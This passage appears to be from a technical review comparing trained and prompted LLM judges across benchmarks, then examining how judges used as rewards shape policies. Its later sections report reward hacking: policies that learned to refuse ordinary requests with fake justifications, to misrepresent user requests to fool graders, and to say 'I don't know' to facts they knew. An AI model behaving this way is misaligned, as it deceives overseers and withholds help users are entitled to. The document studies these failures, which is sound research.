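To measure what judge training adds, a researcher has to start the trained and prompted judges from the same model. Matching size alone isn't enough, because a 2025 model with 14 billion parameters may judge as well as a 2024 model with 32 billion. A developer who only wants the best judge can compare models of any size, but must also consider their cost.

Both judges also need enough tokens to finish. A limit that suits a judge trained to write short critiques may cut off a general model that reasons at length. If the limit stops the general model from reaching a verdict in 10% of its judgments, and the test counts a pair as correct only when the judge is right in both orders, truncation alone makes the model fail $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$ of pairs, assuming failures are independent between the two orders.

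The test data should come from a different source than the training data and be labelled by a different annotator. If the same annotator labelled both, a trained judge can score higher by learning that annotator's habits, which the prompted model has had no chance to learn.

A less obvious advantage comes from choosing the checkpoint, the saved version of the judge that the developers publish. If they choose the version with the highest score on a benchmark, they partly choose the luckiest. A judge that is right on 93% of 3,000 pairs has a standard error of

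$$\sqrt{\frac{0.93 \times 0.07}{3000}} \approx 0.47 \text{ points}$$

The best of ten equally good checkpoints with independent errors would score about 1.54 standard errors, or 0.7 points, above its true accuracy. Checkpoints from one training run share many errors, so the real inflation is probably smaller. But choosing the checkpoint with the highest benchmark score also favours one whose real strengths suit that benchmark.

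### J1 against DeepSeek-R1

J1-Llama-70B, from 2025, is an old model by now, but its published results include scores for two general reasoning models, one with the same starting point and one much larger. The table gives accuracy in percent. In the last two rows, Whitehouse and colleagues count a pair as right only if the judge is right in both orders. In the other rows, they use a single order.

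| Test | Llama-3.3-70B, the starting model | R1-Distilled-Llama-70B | EvalPlanner, 70B | J1, 70B | o1-mini | DeepSeek-R1, 671B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference | 65.9 | 66.1 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 65.7 | 68.0 |
| PPE Correctness | 65.7 | 71.1 | 70.2 | 72.9 | 71.3 | 76.5 |
| RewardBench | 85.4 | 86.9 | 93.8 | 93.3 | 87.1 | 90.6 |
| RM-Bench | 69.5 | 80.8 | 82.1 | 82.7 | 80.8 | 88.6 |
| JudgeBench | 48.6 | 46.0 | 56.6 | 60.0 | 64.2 | 68.9 |
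| FollowBenchEval | 52.2 | 54.6 | 65.4 | 69.3 | 62.9 | 71.7 |

R1-Distilled-Llama-70B started from the same Llama model as J1 and learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1 from 800,000 examples of its reasoning. J1 beats it on all six tests. The lead is largest on JudgeBench (14.0 points) and FollowBenchEval (14.7), the two tests that require the right verdict in both orders. It is 6.4 points on RewardBench and between 0.2 and 1.9 on the other three tests.

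J1 was trained on every pair in both orders, so some of its largest leads may come from verdicts that depend less on the order of the responses, rather than from more accurate judgment. The 8B results on JudgeBench fit this explanation. Training raised accuracy averaged over the two orders only from 54.9% to 57.3%, but raised the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders from 32.3% to 42.0%. Whitehouse and colleagues do not report separate scores for each order for the distilled model, so the explanation remains untested at 70B.

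The token limit may have mattered too. The distilled model did worse than its starting model on JudgeBench but better on the other five tests. The team limited inference to 4,096 tokens. If this limit also applied to the distilled model, it could have cut off long critiques of JudgeBench's difficult pairs, and a single missing verdict would have been enough to fail a pair.

Comparing EvalPlanner with J1 helps separate the effect of the training pairs from that of reinforcement learning. EvalPlanner learned from the same pairs as J1, but by Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model to prefer good critiques over bad ones from a prepared set. At 70B, EvalPlanner improved on the starting model by 8.0 points on JudgeBench, compared with 11.4 for J1, and scored half a point higher than J1 on RewardBench. Most of the improvement at that size therefore didn't require J1's form of reinforcement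 learning. The method made more difference at 8B, where EvalPlanner scored 30.2% on JudgeBench and J1 scored 42.0%.

DeepSeek-R1 beats J1 on five of the six tests. J1 wins only on RewardBench, the benchmark the team used to choose J1's checkpoint. By the earlier estimate, luck in that choice would account for at most about 0.7 points of J1's 2.7-point lead. The rest of the lead is probably real, but it may be specific to RewardBench.

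Whitehouse and colleagues explain it by the kind of task, using the benchmark's four categories.

| RewardBench category | Llama-3.3-70B | J1, 70B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.9 | 96.1 | 95.3 |
| Difficult chat | 77.4 | 90.1 | 83.6 |
| Safety | 77.6 | 91.9 | 86.4 |
| Reasoning | 89.6 | 94.9 | 97.4 |

On RewardBench, DeepSeek-R1 is better on mathematics and programming, while J1 is better on difficult chat and safety. From this, the team concludes that J1 outperforms DeepSeek-R1 on tasks whose answers no program can check. But on the 10,200 human votes in PPE Preference, DeepSeek-R1 leads by 68.0 to 66.3, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. J1's advantage in chat and safety therefore holds for RewardBench's pairs but not for open-ended requests in general.

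With a majority vote over 32 critiques, J1 reached 73.7% on PPE Correctness and 67.0% on PPE Preference, still lower than DeepSeek-R1 scored with a single verdict. In a later version of the paper, Whitehouse and colleagues add a 32B judge based on Qwen and claim that it outperforms o1-mini, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 on some benchmarks, so the ranking depends on the benchmark.

### How close JudgeLRM's tests are to its training data

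Chen and colleagues claim that JudgeLRM-7B outperforms DeepSeek-R1 by 2.79% in F1. The scores in their main table differ by slightly less.

| PandaLM test set | JudgeLRM, 7B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 78.28 | 78.67 |
| Precision | 74.90 | 77.51 |
| Recall | 75.74 | 69.97 |
| F1 | 75.05 | 72.48 |

JudgeLRM's 2.57-point lead over DeepSeek-R1 in F1 comes entirely from recall. DeepSeek-R1 has higher precision and agrees with the human labels slightly more often, by about four items in 1,000. When Chen and colleagues leave out ties, about 10% of the test set, JudgeLRM leads on every measure. The two judges are close, and the winner depends on how the test treats ties. That is still a good result for a 7B model whose F1 was 59.81 before training.

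JudgeLRM was trained on the JudgeLM training set, which contains 100,000 comparisons scored by GPT-4. One of its two test sets also comes from JudgeLM and uses GPT-4's scores as the correct answers, so a judge can do well on it by imitating GPT-4. The table has no DeepSeek-R1 results for that set. The other test set, PandaLM, is fairer because people labeled it, though the task is still the one used in training, comparing two answers to an instruction.

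The paper also compares reinforcement learning with supervised training, using the same starting models and data. On JudgeLM's test set, agreement was higher with reinforcement learning by only 0.1 points for the 3B judge and 1.7 for the 7B judge. On PandaLM, it was higher by 7.1 and 4.7 points. What these judges learned through reinforcement learning thus seems to have transferred better to human labels.

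A multimodal experiment suggests the same. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests judges on MJ-Bench, an image-judgment benchmark that none of them had trained on. The judge trained by supervised learning scored 49.40% on safety, far below the untrained model's 73.07%, while the one trained by reinforcement learning generalised much better. The paper suggests that supervised training can teach a judge the wording of its training prompts instead of the task.

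*JudgePanel* (2026) surveys existing judges and finds the opposite ranking. At comparable sizes, judges trained only by reinforcement learning did worse than those that had supervised training. These judges also differ in starting models and data, so the result is weaker evidence about the training method than JudgeLRM's matched comparison. *JudgePanel* also finds that specialised judges don't consistently outperform general models, even at 70 billion parameters.

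### Trained judges against newer general models

Lai and colleagues report accuracy on the same pairs for three trained 32B judges and for general models released in 2025.

| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trained to judge* | | | |
| Reward Reasoning Model, 32B | 74.7 | 88.5 | 65.1 |
| RM-R1, 32B, distilled start | 73.2 | 84.2 | 64.9 |
| RM-R1, 32B, Qwen instruct start | 75.1 | 87.1 | 65.6 |
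| *Prompted* | | | |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 72.5 | 87.8 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 87.9 | 65.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 77.5 | 91.9 | 66.8 |
| GPT-5, thinking | 76.0 | 92.6 | 64.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4 | 90.1 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1 | 92.0 | 62.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 79.9 | 93.1 | 68.7 |

None of the trained judges beats Qwen3-14B by more than a point on any test, even though Qwen3-14B is a general model half their size with no judge training. Judge training may still have improved them, because they started from older Qwen models.

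Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads the best trained judge on each test by 3 to 5 points, but two other frontier models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, score below all three trained judges on PPE Preference. The human votes in that test depend heavily on taste, and a judge trained on preference data may predict taste better than a stronger reasoner can.

Training a newer model narrows the gap on some tests. With the R-Align reward, Qwen3-14B matched Gemini 3 Pro on RewardBench 2 and came within about a point of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its HelpSteer3 result is less informative because the model was trained on that dataset's training set. On PPE Preference, it barely improved. Outcome-only training raised accuracy only slightly on all three tests, so a model that already reasons well may gain less from learning to judge.

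### An unfamiliar field: law

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (October 2026) tested trained judges on tasks further from their training data and compared them with newer frontier models. Their benchmark, *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, contains 1,331 pairs of responses to legal tasks in Chinese, at five levels from recalling statutes to drafting indictments. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. The table gives accuracy in percent for three trained judges and five prompted models. "Branch-and-Rethink" is the two-pass judge described earlier.

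| Judge | Overall | Knowledge | Understanding | Analysis | Decision | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.85 | 91.83 | 81.36 | 87.00 | 87.50 | 82.66 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.66 | 92.97 | 78.73 | 88.06 | 72.97 | 81.85 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.29 | 80.23 | 73.25 | 82.76 | 77.53 | 70.97 |
| Branch-and-Rethink, 8B (trained) | 78.25 | 78.43 | 73.46 | 83.16 | 76.52 | 75.81 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.69 | 76.47 | 68.86 | 79.97 | 76.86 | 70.56 |
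| Reward Reasoning Model, 7B (trained) | 69.20 | 64.87 | 63.60 | 75.07 | 73.14 | 62.90 |
| RM-R1, 7B, Qwen instruct start (trained) | 68.22 | 66.67 | 66.45 | 69.10 | 70.61 | 66.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.78 | 62.58 | 60.75 | 67.11 | 69.59 | 69.76 |

General judge training seems to transfer a little. Branch-and-Rethink scores 2.6 points above the model it was built on, Qwen3-8B, and RM-R1 scores 2.4 points above its own, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With 1,331 pairs, a single score has a standard error of about 1.1 to 1.3 points, so each gain on its own could partly be chance.

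How far trained judges trail frontier models depends on the task. Branch-and-Rethink trails Claude Opus 4.7 by 3.8 points on analysis but by 13.4 on knowledge. A plausible reason is that judge training can teach a model how to compare two arguments but not the statutes it needs to check them. Huang and colleagues also tested LegalOne-8B, a general model specialised in law. It scored 83.50% on knowledge, above Branch-and-Rethink, but only 54.84% on writing, so legal knowledge alone doesn't make a good judge either. Larger models don't win at every level, since the 8B judge beat GPT-5.5 on decisions, such as predicting a court's sentence.

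The team then used GRPO to train judges for law, rewarding them for the correct preference. GPT-5.2 had labelled the 39,000 training pairs by scoring responses against reference answers.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 75.69 | 65.78 |
| GRPO, 6,000 pairs | 76.15 | 63.82 |
| GRPO, 39,000 pairs | 78.96 | 70.81 |
| Scalar reward model, 39,000 pairs | 72.95 | 72.58 |
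| Prompt with a reference answer | 82.26 | 71.11 |

Training on 39,000 legal pairs brought Qwen3-8B to 78.96%, less than a percentage point above Branch-and-Rethink, which had no law-specific training. Giving the untrained model a reference answer worked better than any of the training. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend prompting a strong general model and adding reference answers where they exist. This is reasonable for tasks that have reference answers, but it doesn't help developers whose tasks have none. The table doesn't show whether a trained judge would gain as much from a reference answer.

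The benchmark's construction may favor general models. For tasks that a rule couldn't score, a proprietary model scored the responses using rubrics written by legal annotators, and the team kept a pair only if a person agreed with the resulting preference. This removed pairs that the proprietary model got wrong but a different kind of judge might have gotten right. In a blind recheck of 5% of the pairs, people agreed with one another only about 80% of the time, so small differences between the highest scores may not be meaningful.

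### Judging by one criterion at a time

Most judge training uses a single label for the better response in each pair. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such judges can also apply separate criteria. Human annotators compared pairs of responses to prompts with images and chose the better response under each of several criteria, such as logic, accuracy and conciseness, so one response may be labeled more logical and the other more concise.

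Two of the judges, R1-Reward and LLaVA-Critic-R1, were trained by reinforcement learning from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so they can be compared with their starting model. The measures in the table are:

- "All right" is the share of prompts on which the judge is right under every criterion.
- "Trade-off noticed" is the share of prompts with conflicting human preferences on which the judge also prefers different responses under conflicting criteria.
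- "Conflict resolved" is the share of conflicting pairs of criteria on which it gets both right.

| Task and judge | Average accuracy | All right | Trade-off noticed | Conflict resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.39 | 9.41 | 36.14 | 17.28 |
| Open-ended, R1-Reward | 55.83 | 17.73 | 45.63 | 20.36 |
| Open-ended, LLaVA-Critic-R1 | 55.74 | 18.39 | 39.32 | 17.96 |
| Open-ended, o4-mini | 69.67 | 32.78 | 64.56 | 43.11 |
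| Reasoning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.34 | 16.67 | 66.06 | 25.62 |
| Reasoning, R1-Reward | 54.50 | 19.05 | 62.39 | 24.56 |
| Reasoning, LLaVA-Critic-R1 | 53.18 | 16.67 | 49.54 | 16.37 |
| Reasoning, o4-mini | 80.85 | 53.17 | 83.49 | 65.84 |

On open-ended tasks, both trained judges improved on every measure. On reasoning tasks, average accuracy fell slightly, and both judges detected trade-offs in fewer of the 109 prompts with conflicts. The drop was only four prompts for R1-Reward but 18 for LLaVA-Critic-R1.

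The starting model's higher score for noticing trade-offs is not clear evidence of skill. A judge that tosses a coin for each criterion notices a trade-off on a prompt with $n$ criteria with probability

$$1 - 2^{1-n}$$

which is 75% for three criteria. It resolves 25% of the conflicts, because it has to be right twice. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 25.62% on reasoning tasks is almost exactly at that level. LLaVA-Critic-R1's 16.37% is below it, as one would expect of a judge that tends to prefer the same response under every criterion. Training on one overall label may encourage this habit.

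The choice of pairs also helps explain the lack of a gain. For reasoning tasks, the team kept only pairs in which both final answers were right or both were wrong. A judge that has learned to work out the answer and reward the response that reaches it can't use that skill to choose between the two responses.

Training consistently improved accuracy on one criterion, visual grounding, or how well a response draws on what the image shows. On reasoning tasks, R1-Reward's accuracy on this criterion rose from 46.91% to 58.02%, while its accuracy on invented or false claims fell from 55.17% to 46.55%. Xiong and colleagues conclude that training on overall preferences doesn't carry over to separate criteria.

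Three models trained with GRPO to solve mathematical and visual problems got better at solving them, but noticed fewer trade-offs and resolved fewer conflicts when they judged reasoning. Although these models were not trained as judges, the results suggest that a general reasoning model can also lose some flexibility as a judge.

### Cost, consistency and small size

Frontier models now give more accurate verdicts on most of these tests, so the case for a trained judge rests largely on practical advantages. Parameter counts can make the saving in cost look larger than it is. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, whereas J1-Llama-70B uses all of its 70 billion. J1 needs much less memory, but it saves computation only if DeepSeek-R1's output is more than

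$$\frac{70}{37} \approx 1.9$$

times as long, leaving aside the cost of reading the prompt.

The saving in computation is clearer for smaller trained judges. Branch-and-Rethink matched DeepSeek-R1 on law with about a fifth of the computation per token. But a developer can also choose a small general model. In the comparison by Lai and colleagues, Qwen3-4B with thinking came within a point of the best trained 32B judge on RewardBench 2. The 32B judges beat it by 0.7 to 2.6 points on HelpSteer3 and by 3.4 to 4.1 on PPE Preference.

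A small trained judge can become even more accurate when it scores one response at a time instead of comparing two. The pointwise 8B version of J1 ranked 57.7% of JudgeBench pairs correctly. The pairwise 8B judge chose correctly in both presentation orders for 42.0% of pairs, and the pairwise 70B judge did so for 60.0%. On PPE Preference, which is based on human votes, Whitehouse and colleagues found that the pointwise 70B judge ranked only 50.6% of pairs correctly when it scored each response once. It reached 65.1% when 32 scores were averaged, but the extra scoring uses up much of the computation that pointwise judging saves.

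Consistency improves when developers train for it. Besides the J1 results, Chen and colleagues report that JudgeLRM gave contradictory verdicts less often than its starting model when the order of the responses was swapped, and favoured the first response less. Training a model to judge doesn't guarantee this, since *JudgePanel* finds position bias in most specialised judges. The paper's own compact judge was the most consistent model tested, ahead of 70B models five times its size.

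It is harder to establish whether trained judges are more consistent than the strongest prompted ones. J1-Llama-70B changed its verdict on 20.6% of JudgeBench pairs when the two responses were swapped. DeepSeek-R1 was right in both orders on 68.9% of pairs, so it changed its verdict on at most 31.1%, but the J1 paper doesn't give the actual rate. DeepSeek-R1 was also right in both orders more often than J1-Llama-70B, and a developer who needs correct verdicts gains little from consistency if the judge makes the same mistake in both orders.

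## What a trained judge teaches the model it rewards

On a benchmark, each of a judge's mistakes affects only one item's score. When the same judge trains a policy, the policy can learn to produce more and more of the responses the judge overrates. The reward then rises while the quality it is meant to measure doesn't, which is called reward hacking. Two judges with equal accuracy can therefore train very different policies, depending on how easily a policy can learn to exploit their mistakes.

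### Measuring reward hacking with a gold standard

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) from Yale and Meta used GPT-OSS-120B as a gold standard for response quality. It scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and the team trained smaller judges to reproduce those scores. They then used these judges to train policies, and GPT-OSS-120B scored the policies' responses to 1,000 new requests. If a policy's score rises with its own judge but falls with the gold standard, the policy has exploited the judge. The design can't show whether people would like the responses.

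The judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned from examples to output only a score. The reasoning judges, which went up to 8 billion parameters because of their cost, first learned to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning as well as its scores. They then trained with GRPO on the reward

$$R = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

where $\hat{s}$ is the judge's score and $s$ the gold standard's. An unreadable score earned −1. This is an outcome-only reward, and a judge that gives 5 where the gold standard gives 7 still earns 0.95. The GRPO stage mainly taught the judges to finish properly, cutting the share of malformed outputs from between 5% and 10% to under 1%. So these judges did have reinforcement learning on judging, but most of their skill came from imitation.

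Each judge then trained the instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B as policies with GRPO. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps, which took about 120 hours. The reasoning judges needed as many processors as the policies did.

### Similar agreement, opposite results

With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them. Their gold-standard scores rose at first and then fell sharply. A larger judge delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14B judge didn't prevent the fall. The team also tried a penalty for drifting from the starting policy at four strengths, and none of them prevented it.

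Gold-standard scores kept rising with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges. The table shows how closely several judges agree with the gold standard, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Average reasoning | Agreement | Policies under the gold standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | None | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics from GPT-OSS-120B | None | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
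| 8B, reinforcement learning only | Not reported | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, imitation then reinforcement learning | Not reported | 85.9 | Kept improving |
| 8B, imitation then reinforcement learning | 982 tokens | 89.3 | Kept improving |

A judge's agreement with the gold standard doesn't predict how well the policies trained with it will turn out. The 14B judge with rubrics agreed with the gold standard slightly more than any reasoning judge did, and policies still exploited it. The 4B judge that had imitated GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning and the 8B judge trained only with reinforcement learning differed in agreement by less than 0.1 points, but only the 4B judge trained policies that scored well.

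The judges trained by reinforcement learning alone most closely match the outcome-only judges in earlier sections, and the policies trained against them ended up like those trained against non-reasoning judges. Writing a critique before the score was therefore not enough to produce a different kind of policy. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold standard's reasoning is essential, and that supervising the process may matter more than supervising the outcome.

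The judge's size and training also mattered. Policies trained with a 1.7B reasoning judge got worse late in training, but less so than those trained with a 1.7B non-reasoning judge. An untrained Qwen3-4B judge, prompted to reason and score, soon gave its policies high rewards, but their scores under the gold standard improved only a little.

### How the successful policies earned their scores

Liu and colleagues found that the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge had learned to decline ordinary requests and to add text that made the refusal look justified to a judge. Its high gold-standard scores came from this tactic, not from better answers, and it used the tactic consistently in more than 100 responses they inspected.

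GPT-OSS-120B accepted these responses even though it was instructed to look for text written to win a high score. The team rewrote the instructions several times to target this pattern, without success. In one published example, the gold-standard judge repeats the policy's false justification in its reasoning, finds the refusal appropriate and awards a 9. Here the judge accepted the policy's claims too readily, which is the opposite of inventing faults.

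The same policy also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each model's responses with those of a baseline model. A second Llama policy, trained with a pairwise 8B reasoning judge, did even better. It too had learned to mislead the judge, by adding text that misrepresented what the user had asked for. The table gives scores in percent, adjusted for style.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
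|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the pairwise judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the 4B pointwise judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.5 | 9.2 |

An 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 almost certainly doesn't write as well as o3, so these scores mostly measure how easily GPT-4.1 can be misled. The Qwen policies trained with the pointwise judges scored lower on this benchmark, and Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to the different starting models.

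Both findings have a plausible common explanation, though the study doesn't test it. Training pushed every policy to exploit its judge's weaknesses. A judge trained only to predict scores has weaknesses that the gold standard doesn't share, so responses that exploit them don't score well with the gold standard. A judge that has learned to reason like GPT-OSS-120B probably shares many of its weaknesses, so responses that mislead the small judge also mislead the large one. The reasoning judges would then be closer copies of the gold standard without being harder to fool. Human ratings of the responses would show how much of the advantage remains.

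The misleading responses also took a long time to appear. Gold-standard scores rose slowly until some point between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster. A team that stopped at step 500 would have seen modest, steady progress and might have concluded that the judge was safe to use.

### What longer reasoning buys

To test the effect of length, Liu and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B reason with low, medium or high effort and trained an 8B judge on each kind of reasoning.

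| Effort | Average reasoning | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 tokens | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 tokens | 86.0 |
| High | 982 tokens | 89.3 |

Each judge learned to reason at its own length, so this test avoids the main problem with the Reward Reasoning Model experiment, which cut off judges that had learned to write more. Going from 43 to 200 tokens raised agreement by 6.1 points, or about 3.9 points per 100 tokens. The next 781 tokens raised it by 3.4 points, or about 0.4 per 100.

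The longest critiques seem more useful for training policies than the judges' agreement alone would suggest. Policies trained with the low-effort judge exploited it soonest and most severely. Those trained with the medium-effort judge did better, and those trained with the high-effort judge did best on average. The low-effort judge's weakness may be partly due to its smaller training set, about 125,000 examples compared with 165,000 for each of the others. The high-effort judge's policies also owed their scores partly to misleading text, so the extra reasoning may have made the judge a better copy of GPT-OSS-120B without making it better at recognising good answers.

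### Two judges with the same benchmark scores

The R-Align paper reports another case in which judges of similar accuracy produced different policies. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B once with the 32B Reward Reasoning Model as judge and once with an untrained Qwen3-14B. The two judges' accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks.

For each request, the judge compared the policy's response with one that another model had written in advance. The policy received +1 if the judge preferred its response and −1 otherwise. It also received −1 if its response was longer than the prepared one by more than 60% for short responses or 40% for long ones. This limit covered only the visible response, not the policy's thinking.

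Reward rose steadily with both judges. The policy's average score on tests of science, programming, instruction following and general conversation kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the judge but collapsed with the Reward Reasoning Model.

Lai and colleagues attribute the collapse to spurious correctness, which was about 17 to 26 percentage points higher for the Reward Reasoning Model than for Qwen3-14B on the three benchmarks. They argue that a policy amplifies whatever superficial features such a judge rewards. This explanation is plausible, but the judges also differ in size, starting model and training, and the experiment doesn't identify which features the policy exploited.

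### Policies trained with R-Align judges

A better-controlled comparison uses three versions of each Qwen3 judge: untrained, trained with an outcome-only reward, and trained with R-Align, which also requires a sound critique. Lai and colleagues used each version to train Qwen3-8B in the same way, then tested the resulting policies on eight benchmarks. A program can check the answers on five: two years of AIME competition problems, science questions, programming and precise instruction following. Language models grade the other three, WildBench, Arena-Hard-V2 and MultiChallenge. The table's last column is the average reported in the paper, and the other two columns average the paper's scores by type of test.

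| Judge that trained the policy | Five checkable tests | Three model-graded tests | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 57.8 | 47.4 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 57.2 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, outcome-only | 53.7 | 64.1 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Align | 55.4 | 66.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 56.0 | 64.4 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, outcome-only | 55.8 | 65.2 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, R-Align | 57.0 | 69.5 | 61.7 |

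Policies trained with R-Align judges scored best on average, about 2 points above those trained with outcome-only judges at both sizes. Outcome-only training made the 8B judge 6.5 points more accurate on RewardBench 2, but the policy trained with it averaged half a point less than the one trained with the untrained judge. At 14B, outcome-only training of the judge raised the policy's average by only 0.3 points.

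The results are less favourable than the average suggests on the five checkable tests, where every policy scored below the one that training had started from. Scores fell most with the 8B outcome-only judge, which lowered the 2025 AIME score from 67.6 to 58.3. The loss was smaller with the R-Align version, which gave an AIME score of 64.2, but the untrained 8B judge gave better results across the checkable tests as a group. With the 8B R-Align judge, the policy's score for precise instruction following fell from 32.0 to 26.9.

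All of the overall improvement therefore comes from tests that language models grade. One of these is Arena-Hard-V2, on which Liu and colleagues showed that a policy can score highly by misleading the grader. The results of Lai and colleagues give no sign that their policies did this, and the policies trained on conversational requests, so a real gain on such requests is to be expected. But we can't tell from the scores alone whether the responses became better or just more persuasive.

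Lai and colleagues also correlated their judges' benchmark results with the average scores of the policies trained with those judges. Across three benchmarks, the correlations ranged from 0.92 to 0.96 for the share of pairs that a judge gets right for the right reason, and from 0.22 to 0.38 for plain accuracy.

These figures apparently rest on only seven judges, the six in the table and the Reward Reasoning Model. If the seven were independent, a correlation of 0.947 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.68 to 0.99, and one of 0.366 would have an interval of about −0.53 to 0.88, so the intervals would overlap. The judges aren't independent, though, since six of them come from two starting models.

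The results of outcome-only training also don't fit the overall pattern. At 14B, it lowered the share of pairs judged right for the right reason on all three benchmarks, but the policy improved slightly. At 8B, it raised that share on two of the three, but the policy got slightly worse. Both policy changes are small enough to be due to chance. The correlation supports checking a judge's reasons before using it, but it isn't precise enough to rank judges with similar scores.

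### Giving the verdict before the critique

R-Align relies on a sound critique leading to a sound verdict. A mistaken critique could likewise lead a judge to a wrong verdict when it would otherwise have been right. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* by changing the order in which prompted judges wrote their outputs. In their experiment, "critique" means only the visible explanation.

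The judges assessed answers to medical and scientific questions against a list of criteria, each with a weight. For every criterion, a judge decided whether the answer met it, and the policy's reward was

$$r = \frac{\text{sum of the weights of the criteria met}}{\text{sum of the positive weights}}$$

Criteria with negative weights describe faults, so meeting one lowers the reward. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and an answer meets the first two, its reward is 0.8. If the judge marks the first as unmet because of a fault that isn't there, the reward drops to 0.3.

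The team compared judges that explained before deciding, judges that decided before explaining, and judges that gave only a verdict. Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B served as judges, and each trained two small policies, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters. Four tests for each pair of judge and policy gave 16 comparisons. GPT-OSS-120B graded the results.

Deciding first gave the best policy, or tied for the best, in 12 of the 16 comparisons. It did so in all eight with the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B, but in only four of the eight with GPT-OSS-20B. Many of the differences were smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The table shows typical results for the 3B judge, on a scale from 0 to 1.

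| Policy and test | Critique first | Verdict only | Verdict first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, RaR-Science | 0.302 | 0.340 | 0.346 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ResearchQA | 0.371 | 0.398 | 0.414 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, RaR-Science | 0.516 | 0.516 | 0.528 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, HealthBench | 0.260 | 0.254 | 0.261 |

One possible explanation, from Zhang and colleagues, is that a weak judge writes an inaccurate critique and then gives a verdict to match it. The largest gain, on RaR-Science with the 1.5B policy, fits this explanation well, because omitting the critique helped almost as much as moving it after the verdict. The other results fit less well. A critique written after the verdict can't change it, so judges that decide first should give much the same verdicts as judges that give only a verdict. But with the 3B judge, deciding first beat giving only a verdict in seven of eight comparisons and tied in the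 other. Asking for a critique may change the verdict even when the critique comes later, or some of the differences may be due to chance.

The team also checked the verdicts against the majority view of three stronger models. Judges that wrote the critique first were better at spotting unmet criteria than judges that decided first, but they also rejected more criteria that the answer did meet. Writing the critique first therefore made these judges stricter, a shift in threshold similar to the one that rewards caused in the critics described earlier. Judges that decided first gave the most accurate verdicts in five of eight settings, and their explanations supported their verdicts more often in seven of eight.

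Differences in how finely the judges distinguished between answers don't explain the results. With the 3B judge, deciding first produced more groups in which every answer earned the same reward, and such groups give GRPO no training signal. For the 1.5B policy in medicine, their share rose from 7.3% to 12.6%, yet the policy scored higher on both medical tests.

A check with a 7B policy and a 7B judge gave mixed results. Deciding first beat explaining first on three of four tests, by 0.001 to 0.009, but lost by 0.035 on the fourth, so its average was lower. These judges were not trained to judge, and training that corrects a judge's mistakes might make its critiques less likely to mislead it. For now, the result is a reason to test both orders when a small prompted judge supplies the reward.

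### Doubts that become refusals

GRPO only compares responses to the same request, so it makes no difference if a judge marks all of them down equally. Strictness does matter when a policy can avoid it, for example by declining to answer.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied this with short factual questions. In 814 training runs, two policies with 7 and 8 billion parameters learned to answer or to say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" always scored 0.5. Answering therefore had a higher expected reward only if the judge was more than 50% likely to accept the answer.

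Suppose a policy gives the right answer seven times and says "I don't know" once. If the judge accepts the answer, GRPO gives each of the seven an advantage of +0.38 and the refusal −2.65. If the judge rejects the answer, the signs reverse, and training strongly favours the refusal.

Before training, Llama-3.1-8B named Rome as the capital of the Roman Empire in all 32 samples. After 120 steps with Qwen3.5-9B as a strict judge, it said it didn't know. It also refused to name 98% of the 187 capitals of former states that it had named correctly before, none of which had appeared in training. It still named the capitals of present-day countries.

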